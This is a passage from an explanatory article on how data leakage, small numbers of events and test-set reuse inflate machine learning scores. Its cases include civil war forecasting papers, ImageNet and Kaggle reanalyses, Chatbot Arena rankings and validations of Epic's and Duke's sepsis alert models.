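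The data in the fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues (2019), had hardly any missing values. The inputs included variables that gave away the outcome, such as other researchers' counts of civil wars in progress. The paper also predicted a different outcome, whether a war was under way rather than whether one began. A war was under way in 14% of country-years.

| | Score | Best complex model, reported | Corrected | Best logistic regression, reported | Corrected |
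|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUROC | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | AUROC | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 97.2% |

Kaufman's team compared their models with a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan tried a rule that predicts war if there was a war the year before. That rule is right 97.5% of the time, and none of the corrected models beat it. An accuracy of 97.4% in predicting ongoing war therefore shows little more than that wars tend to last more than a year.

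The corrected figures also have weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan had to fill in missing values in Muchlinski's test set too, and they do not recommend testing any model on data with 95% of the values missing. With only 19 outbreaks, an AUROC of 0.64 has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way by a standard formula, so the difference between 0.64 and 0.68 could easily be chance. The drop from 0.94 to 0.64 is far too large to be chance. The re-examination shows that the evidence for complex models was an artefact, but it does not show that logistic regression is better.

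Small numbers of events were a problem even without leakage. Blair and Sambanis (2020) proposed a model based on theories of how conflicts escalate and reported that it outperformed four alternatives, with an AUROC of 0.85. Their test set had 15,744 rows and 11 outbreaks. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that AUROC, and found that none of the four differences was statistically significant (p-values from 0.14 to 0.34). Blair and Sambanis had also smoothed the ROC curve before measuring the area under it. With 11 events, the raw curve climbs in 11 steps, and other researchers found that using the raw curve instead completely changed the results. Nine of the 12 papers reported no significance test or measure of uncertainty when comparing models.

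### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types.

| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score the model on its own training data |
| Joint preprocessing | They fill gaps or add copies of rare events before splitting the data |
| Joint feature selection | They use all the data, including test cases, to choose the input variables |
| Duplicates | The same case appears in both sets |
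| Illegitimate features | An input stands in for the outcome, as blood pressure drugs do for high blood pressure |
| Temporal leakage | The training set contains cases from later dates than the test set |
| Dependent cases | Both sets contain records of the same patient, country or other unit |
| Sampling bias | The test set does not represent the cases that the claim is about |

Joint preprocessing is especially risky with rare events, because analysts often duplicate the events to give them more weight in training. If an analyst adds nine copies of each event and then splits the data in half at random, each event in the test half has a 99.8% chance of having an identical copy in the training half. A model can then get high recall just by memorising the training events. Copying only the training events, after the split, avoids this.

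Kapoor and Narayanan count sampling bias as leakage because it also inflates the score. They acknowledge that this is broader than the usual meaning of leakage, since no information has to pass from the test set to the model. One of their examples is a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose.

Some leakage involves no outcomes. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), a benchmark of how much different mistakes inflate AUROC, separates steps that use the outcomes of test cases, as Muchlinski's imputation did, from steps that use only their inputs, such as rescaling a variable by its average over all the data. According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, a step is leakage if it uses information that would not have been available before the prediction in the intended use. For example, a hospital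 that scores patients one at a time as they arrive can't rescale their blood results by an average that includes next month's patients.

In their 2023 paper *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The latest update to their website of the same name, from May 2024, raised the count to 648 papers in 30 fields. In one review on the list, 156 of 171 papers predicting court decisions and other legal outcomes had errors. In a review of satellite imaging, all 17 papers had errors. The total depends on which fields somebody has checked, and some entries cover only one or two papers already under suspicion, so it is not an error rate. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published on AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the total is a vast underestimate.

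They propose that researchers complete a "model info sheet" with 21 questions about how they separated the data, why each input is legitimate and whether the test set matches the claim. The sheets would have exposed the errors in all four civil war papers. Readers could not have found those errors from the text alone. But the answers can be false, and nobody can check them without the code and data.

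### Splitting by time, by group and by class

A random split does not protect against several of these errors. Each alternative protects against different errors, so the choice between them depends on how people will use the model.

Training on earlier cases and testing on later ones stops a model from using the future to predict the past, and shows whether old patterns still hold. Wang used cross-validation, which mixes years across the training and test sets. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained the same models on the years before 1988 and tested them on the rest, AdaBoost's corrected AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.77, while the best logistic regression stayed at about 0.80. Some of the fall may come from less training data or from changes in what causes wars, but someone forecasting next year's wars would face the same changes.

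Splitting by group means putting all the records of a patient, country or hospital on the same side of the split. Otherwise a model can identify the individual and output the label from training. If each patient has ten images and 80% of all images go into the training set at random, nearly every test image will come from a patient who is also in the training set. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but tested on patients who were also in its training set. *Model validation in machine learning* gives two warning signs: scores that are much higher when analysts split by row than when they split by person, and inputs that can be used to predict a person's identity.

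Whether to split country-years by country depends on the model's purpose. A government that wants to know where war might break out next year is asking about countries already in the data, so the model can legitimately use their history. A split by time is then the right test. A researcher who claims to have found general causes of war, valid for countries outside the training data, should hold out whole countries.

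Splitting by class, or stratification, keeps the share of events roughly the same in every part of the data, which protects against parts that have few or no events by chance. If an analyst divided Blair and Sambanis's 11 outbreaks at random among the ten parts of a cross-validation, about three parts would on average have none, and recall and AUROC would be undefined in those parts. Stratification would put one or two outbreaks in each part. But it doesn't prevent leakage, and because it adds no events, the estimate remains very uncertain.

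These splits can also conflict. An analyst who splits by time has to accept however many events the later years contain. Holding out whole countries can remove a large share of the outbreaks from the training data if a few countries account for many of them.

### Choosing between models on a few events

Even with a perfect split, the selection bias in the winner's score depends on how many events the validation set contains. If 20 models each truly detect 50% of events and their errors are independent, the highest recall among them will on average be about

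r + 1.87 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

where r is the true recall, n is the number of events, and 1.87 is the average of the highest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. With 20 events, the winner appears to detect about 71%. With 100 events the figure is 59%, and with 1,000 it is 53%. Adding non-events to the validation set changes none of these figures.

Models trained on the same data usually miss many of the same events, which reduces the bias. A correlation of 0.75 between their scores halves the excess, so the winner on 20 events scores about 60%.

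Testing the selected model on fresh data would show that its recall is only 50%, but the analyst still wouldn't know whether one of the other models was better. Suppose one of the 20 models has a true recall of 60% and the other 19 have 50%. If their errors are independent and the analyst breaks ties at random, 20 validation events are enough to pick the better model only about one time in five. With 1,000 events, the analyst would almost always pick it. The civil war papers compared their models on 11, 19, 29 and 116 outbreaks.

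Tuning does not always do harm. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed large collections of tuning experiments and found that in about 60% of those experiments, the search did not replace an earlier choice with one that did worse on new data.

### Why reusing large test sets did little harm

For almost a decade, image recognition researchers broke the rule that a test set is for a single use. They tried out models on the same test images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of object, and ImageNet, which has 1,000. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether the resulting scores were still reliable. They followed the original procedures to build new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then ran a decade's worth of models on them.

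Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on new CIFAR-10 test images and by 11 to 14 on new ImageNet images. Three things could explain the drop: chance, overfitting to the old test images, or a difference between the old and new images. Chance accounts for about one point either way with 10,000 images. If overfitting had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since researchers had used the old test set for longest when they developed them, but they lost slightly less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet images went with 1.1 extra points on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

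Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. Reusing the original test set had not distorted comparisons between models, but the absolute scores depended heavily on small details of how people had selected the images.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, ran a cleaner test on 120 competitions from the website Kaggle. Kaggle usually splits each competition's test set at random into two parts. Competitors see their score on the public part after each submission, and the private part decides the winner. Since both parts come from the same data, a gap between the two scores suggests overfitting. Most competitions had almost no gap, even after tens of thousands of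 submissions, and among the top entries it was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that this result surprised specialists.

The exceptions are more relevant to rare events. Some competitions with large gaps had very small test sets, including one with 90 public cases. In others, the organisers had split the data by person or by date. One test set had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, so its effective size was much smaller than the number of recordings. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum for a test set that people will use repeatedly.

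That figure is for accuracy, and measuring recall as precisely would take 10,000 events. At the prevalence of civil war outbreaks, this would require about 550,000 country-years, or 86 times as many as Wang had. Even ImageNet would be too small to measure recall precisely for one class, because 10,000 images spread over 1,000 classes leave about ten for each. Recht and colleagues' margin of one point applies to the average over all classes, while recall for a single class with ten images has a margin of around 30 points.

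Forty of the Kaggle competitions used AUROC, which is closer to the rare-event case. Roelofs and colleagues list the sizes of the test sets but not the share of events in them, though many sets were large enough that this omission doesn't matter much. A competition run by the bank Santander had 37,909 public test cases, which would include about 690 events even at a prevalence of 1.8%. The study therefore supports reusing a test set with many hundreds of events, but not one with only 20.

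Theory also supports this. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) estimates overfitting from the length of the shortest description that would let an expert rebuild a model, if the expert knew the field but had learned nothing since the test set came into use. A short description leaves little room for details of the test set. By a standard bound, if that description takes 100 bits, the model's accuracy on 10,000 cases should be within about six points of its true accuracy (with 95% confidence). For recall on 20 events, the same bound exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) extends this approach to AI agents that do machine learning research. It also reviews evidence that overfitting a test set by reusing it is harder when a task has many classes, whereas rare-event prediction usually has two.

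*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) is more pessimistic and describes the bias from repeated decisions on one evaluation set as independent of the set's size. This is wrong for a fixed number of candidates, since the bias in the formula above shrinks with the square root of the number of events, but it may hold if the number of attempts grows with the data. The paper also discusses a "reusable holdout", which adds noise to the scores it returns so that analysts can query it repeatedly with a known guarantee of accuracy. This would be of little use with 20 events, because each event changes recall by five percentage points and the noise would have to be large enough to hide a change of that size.

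Many researchers still tune on the test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) suggests that they consider the comparison fair as long as everybody does it. The ImageNet results give this view some support when a ranking is based on many events. It is a poor defence when there are few events, because luck can decide the ranking even if everyone makes the same number of attempts, and anyone who makes more has an advantage.

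### The best of 27 chatbots

Critics of Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by public vote, complained mainly about an unequal number of attempts. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into a score that accounts for each opponent's strength. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over a rival wins about 64% of the votes between them.

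*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many variants and published only the best. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. The conference version, which doesn't name Meta, adds that the one model the company then published took second place. Kapoor is one of the paper's 13 authors, and most of the others worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

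To see how much luck could affect a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. In a simulation, testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper gives 100 points for ten variants.

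LMArena, the company behind the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and was open to every provider, and that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error. By its analysis, picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and the gain fades as new votes come in. It promised that if a provider had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

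The leaderboard's claim that chance alone can't produce a 50-point gain with that many votes is correct. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, but the noise after 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of only five or six. The simulated variants differed in true skill, so a large part of the gain reflected a real difference in how much voters liked them. But overlapping margins of error don't refute the criticism about selection, because the noise they measure is what makes the best of several scores too high. With margins of about 20 points, like those of the identical copies, the best-scoring of 27 identical models would appear about 20 points better than it was.

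Fresh votes are a good remedy for this kind of luck because they are a new test set for the winning model, and the leaderboard can collect 2,000 of them after a release. Muchlinski's test set covered several years after 2000 and had 19 outbreaks, so researchers who choose a civil war model on data like these may have to wait years for a comparable check.

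## The Epic sepsis alert in US hospitals

Hospitals treat new patients every day, so researchers can test a medical model on new cases much sooner than they can test a model of civil war. They have repeatedly tested one alert in this way, which warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of US hospitals use the alert, which is part of Epic Systems' electronic records software. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis, and early treatment improves the chances of survival.

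Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. The model, a logistic regression, scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold their hospital sets. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed it on data from more than 400,000 patient visits or stays at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

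### Version 1 at the University of Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 of Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%). At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), of which 843 involved sepsis, a precision of 12%. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). The model therefore caught 33% of sepsis cases, compared with the 18% that random alerts at the same rate would have caught on average.

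A correct alert helps little if doctors are already treating the patient. The model flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 alerts.

Epic disputed the findings, objecting that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and left out the tuning a hospital needs before it uses the model (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic also said that the alert threshold was low. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and it could not have changed the AUROC.

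### Labels and timing

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, thought the gap came mainly from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he says Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model developed this way learns to predict which cases doctors will recognise, and when. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

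Version 1 also used antibiotics as a predictor, which is a form of leakage. An antibiotic order often means that a doctor already suspects infection, so it can raise the score without giving the doctor new information.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing of the scores mattered. They used the highest score from each of 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They then repeated the analysis using only scores from before earlier and earlier cut-off times.

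| Scores included | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which rises in severe sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. In the last row, precision is about equal to prevalence, so an alert at that stage was about as informative as picking a patient at random.

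The same model at the same hospital had an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.62, depending on when the researchers stopped counting its scores. Epic's reported range lies between the two. External validation tests a model at a new site, but the label, the timing and the type of patient often change too, so it's unclear from a lower AUROC alone which of these changes caused the drop.

The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 reflects both the model's reliance on doctors and the smaller amount of patient information available at the earlier cut-off, when the median number of clinical orders on record was 22 instead of 79. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.06 more than the comparison model's (0.15 against 0.09), and this difference is a better estimate of the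 effect of relying on doctors' decisions than the full 0.15.

### Variation between hospitals

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined 11 results from three studies of version 1. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and the whole interval was below the range Epic had reported. They estimated that 99.7% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. But each result was based on tens of thousands of patients, which leaves little room for chance, so even modest differences would have produced a high percentage. The range of the results, from 0.54 to 0.72, is more informative.

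The confidence interval describes the average hospital. A hospital deciding whether to use the model needs a prediction interval, which estimates where one new result is likely to fall. For the 11 results, the usual formula gives an interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.80, from no better than chance to about what Epic promised. Even this may be too narrow, because nine of the results came from one hospital network and the other two came from Michigan, over overlapping periods.

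The model's AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals in that network where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. Prevalence alone does not change AUROC, so the patients must have differed in other ways. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

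Conditions can also change within a hospital after a validation. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that version 1 issued many more alerts once the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations.

### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis alert in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients, a process Epic calls localisation. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

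Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had just switched to version 2 of the model. To compare the sites, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of each site's sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
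| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Michigan's precision follows from the other figures by the formula given earlier:

0.60 × 0.041 / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 = 13%

About 50 patients a day at Michigan would have triggered an alert, and six or seven of them would have gone on to develop sepsis.

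MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the highest AUROC but a lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common as in Oregon, MetroHealth's precision would have been about 50% with the same recall and false positive rate. A hospital manager who saw only the AUROCs would have expected MetroHealth's alerts to be the most trustworthy.

Alert thresholds can also fail to transfer between hospitals. A threshold of 14 at Michigan gave the same recall as a threshold of 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, its recall would have dropped below 60%, and the AUROC would not have shown the drop.

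The 60% also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, because those scores were unreliable. They therefore had to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, so the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of all cases. At the other sites the figure was between 48% and 54%. An alert could have given little warning for patients who were septic within an hour of arriving, but the 60% still overstates the share of a hospital's sepsis cases that the model would catch.

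Version 2 still did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold when Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients. At 60% recall, version 1 had a precision of 7% to 14%, about half that of version 2. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so at some sites it performed about as well as Epic had originally reported.

Epic's own figures for version 2 also held up better. The company had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, close to what Wong and colleagues found. But all four health systems had retrained the model on their own past patients before the study. The study therefore tested whether a model keeps working at the same hospital in a later period, which is easier than working unchanged at a new hospital.

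The evidence on whether version 2 still depends on doctors' suspicions is mixed. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a localised version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, and concluded that its performance did not degrade significantly before treatment. But under the sepsis definition used to train the model, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. This exception is important because lactate was the first sign of suspicion in nearly half of the sepsis cases that Kamran and colleagues studied. The AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38 under the same restriction, which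 suggests that the restriction also changed the mix of patients.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

A patient who stays in hospital for a day receives nearly 100 scores. Most studies reduce these to one number per patient, usually the highest. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 both by individual score and by patient, on the same 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. The study used a threshold of 25 and the standard model, without local retraining.

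| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One hospitalisation | One hour of a hospitalisation |
| Score for septic patients | Highest in the 8 hours before sepsis | Highest in the past 2 hours |
| Score for other patients | Highest in the whole stay | Highest in the past 2 hours |
| Outcome | Sepsis during the stay | Sepsis in the next 8 hours |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Precision | 14.5% | 4% |
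| False alarms per correct alert | 6 | 24 |

The same scores can give different results when counted per patient and per hour. Suppose a patient develops sepsis 30 hours after arriving, and the hourly score is above the threshold from hour 5 to hour 8 and again from hour 26 to hour 29. Counting per patient gives one success, because the score was high during the eight hours before sepsis. Counting per hour gives four false alarms from hour 5 to hour 8, when sepsis was more than eight hours away, four misses from hour 22 to hour 25, when sepsis was within eight hours but the score was low, and four correct alerts from hour 26 to hour 29.

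The per-patient method picks a septic patient's score using the time sepsis began, which nobody knows at the bedside. It then discards that patient's earlier false alarms, while a patient without sepsis can produce a false alarm at any time. Recall and the false positive rate therefore cover different lengths of time, and Tuttle and colleagues argue that an AUROC combining them does not correspond to any decision a doctor faces.

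The length of time over which a patient is scored matters because the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. Suppose the scores were random numbers drawn every hour. If every septic patient had eight scores and every other patient had five, a septic patient would have the higher maximum with probability 8/13, giving an AUROC of 0.62 even though the scores were unrelated to sepsis. At Tufts, patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, because the data included people who came to the emergency department and went home.

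A longer stay for the patient without sepsis has the opposite effect. If that patient stayed for 48 hours, the same random scores would give an AUROC of 8/56, or 0.14. Real scores change slowly from hour to hour, so both effects are much weaker in practice. But the second effect may explain why version 1 did worse than chance in the study by Kamran and colleagues. Half of their septic patients met the criteria within five hours, whereas patients without sepsis typically stayed more than three days and had far longer to reach a high score. Using each patient's highest score can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

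Counting every prediction avoids this problem but has its own limits. The result depends on the eight-hour window, so an alert nine hours before sepsis counts as a false alarm even though a doctor might find it useful. If a patient's score stays high all afternoon, a doctor would probably look into it once, but the analysis counts a new alert every hour. Patients with long stays also have more influence on the result. The median patient had 93 predictions at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth.

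The 0.62 figure is also unusually low for this method. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction when looking 12 hours ahead, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 at eight hours. One likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate AUROCs for each hour after admission, so they compared patients only with others who had been in hospital equally long. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and early scores were much more likely to be high. An analysis that pools all the hours therefore gives the model credit for ranking new arrivals above patients on their third day. The lack of local retraining may also have lowered the figure.

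Other data don't always show such a gap. On intensive-care data from Berlin, Do (2026) found that using each patient's peak score gave about the same AUROC as evaluating predictions continuously, but predicting over a fixed horizon lowered the AUROC to 0.61.

The studies agree more closely on precision. In the four health systems, only 2% to 4% of individual scores above the threshold came within the four hours before sepsis, so staff would have to handle 24 to 69 alerts for each case. Version 1 showed the same pattern at Michigan in 2021. Staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, but Healthcare Innovation puts the number at 109 for finding one case within the next four hours.

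Many hospitals limit the burden by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, but this can suppress a correct alert that follows a false one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53. That figure may exaggerate the harm. If an alert at noon correctly warns of sepsis at 6 pm, muting the repeats at 1 pm and 2 pm does the patient no harm, but an hourly evaluation could count those muted hours as misses.

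### Which patients the AUROC compares

The per-patient AUROC of 0.86 at Tufts also hides a large difference between age groups.

| Age | Hospitalisations | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 0.8% |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 8.9% |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 32.2% |

Patients over 69 had 52% of the sepsis cases, and the model was worst at ranking patients in this age group. The pooled AUROC barely reflects this, because only 12% of the pairs it compares consist of two patients over 69. In another 40% of pairs, the septic patient is over 69 and the other is younger. These pairs are easier to rank because older patients tend to have higher scores whether or not they have sepsis.

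A single threshold also has very different effects at different ages. The model flagged nearly a third of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, and this age group produced about 60% of all its false alarms. Among the youngest patients it raised few false alarms but caught only 19 of 54 cases, despite an AUROC of 0.87. (With so few cases, the true recall could be anywhere from about 24% to 49%.)

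The mix of emergency and admitted patients has an even larger effect. Of the encounters that Dutta and colleagues studied, 68% were emergency department visits by people who then went home, hardly any of whom had sepsis. Patients admitted from the emergency department had 74% of the sepsis cases, and the AUROC within this group was 0.75. The pooled AUROC was higher, at 0.89, because more than half of all pairs matched a septic patient from this group with someone who had gone home. Only 15% of pairs matched two patients within the group.

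Differences in the patients studied complicate comparisons between versions and between hospitals. The Michigan studies of version 1 covered only patients admitted to hospital, while the studies of version 2 included emergency visits. Emory and MetroHealth, where version 2 had its highest AUROCs, also had the shortest visits, with a median of about five hours. Wong and colleagues attribute the better results there to simpler cases and to sepsis that began before the patient reached hospital. A larger share of healthy people who were easy to rank probably also raised the AUROCs.

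### What counts as sepsis, and when it begins

No single test shows that a patient has sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying rules to hospital records. Dutta and colleagues compared three sets of rules using the same scores for the same patients. Sepsis-3, which Epic used to train version 2, requires suspected infection and signs of organ damage. SEP-1, which the US government uses to judge hospitals, requires signs of inflammation and organ damage. The Adult Sepsis Event, designed for public health statistics, requires organ damage and a longer course of antibiotics.

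| | Cases | Prevalence | AUROC | AUPRC | Median time from arrival to onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 4.1 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 5.8 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 1.7 hours |

The choice of sepsis definition changed the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 difference between the best and worst sites in the four-system study. The model's AUROC was highest with SEP-1, but its AUPRC, which depends on prevalence, was highest with Sepsis-3. A hospital that buys the model to improve its SEP-1 results can't rely on a score calculated with Sepsis-3.

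Some definitions of sepsis depend on the decisions of the doctors the model is meant to help. Under the rules that Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having suspected infection only if a clinician orders both a culture and antibiotics. A septic patient whom everyone overlooks therefore counts as a negative, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then confirm it. Wong and colleagues considered this risk because staff at their sites saw the alerts, but they found that recorded sepsis rates hadn't changed after the switch to version 2. The models at Tufts and Mass General Brigham ran without showing alerts to staff, so they couldn't have had this effect.

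The recorded onset may also be too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians using descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. Correct alerts came a median of two hours before onset at Tufts and 3.4 hours before at Mass General Brigham. By the clinicians' standard, a typical alert would have been several hours late, even though the evaluation counted it as early. Eight cases are a small sample, and because all of them were sepsis, the survey could not measure how often the clinicians would have given antibiotics to patients who didn't need them.

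### Sepsis Watch in four emergency departments

Another sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, did not lose accuracy at new hospitals. Duke University developed this neural network on patients from 2014 and 2015 and has used it since 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 and the AUPRC from 0.177 to 0.252. At Duke, the AUROC had been 0.88 on data from the original period and 0.94 on later data.

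The researchers did not retrain Sepsis Watch for Ohio, so this was a stricter test of portability than the studies of localised versions of Epic's model. In the preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, an alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours, and each alert suppressed further alerts for eight hours.

The test was easier in other ways. It covered only the first 36 hours of visits that began in an emergency department, where version 2 also does best, and it used Duke's own definition of sepsis. The researchers did not run Epic's model on the same patients. Valan and colleagues disclosed that one author had written software licensed to Cohere Med, a company where three of the other authors worked.

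Staff would still have faced many false alarms. At 60% recall, precision was between 16% and 24%, much like version 2's. The department with the highest AUROC, 0.960, had the lowest precision and AUPRC. At the largest department, a low threshold that caught almost every case would have produced 147 alerts a day, about 47 for each case of sepsis. A higher threshold caught 84% of cases with 29 alerts a day, and one in five of those alerts was correct.

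### Whether the alerts save lives

Epic's main defence of version 1 was that it had helped patients. In 2021 the company pointed to lower mortality at Prisma Health, a hospital system that used the model. After the study by Kamran and colleagues, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that several organisations had reported better outcomes with the same model in other clinical workflows. This defence is reasonable if the evidence is good, because a model with a poor AUROC could still improve care if it prompted staff to check patients more often.

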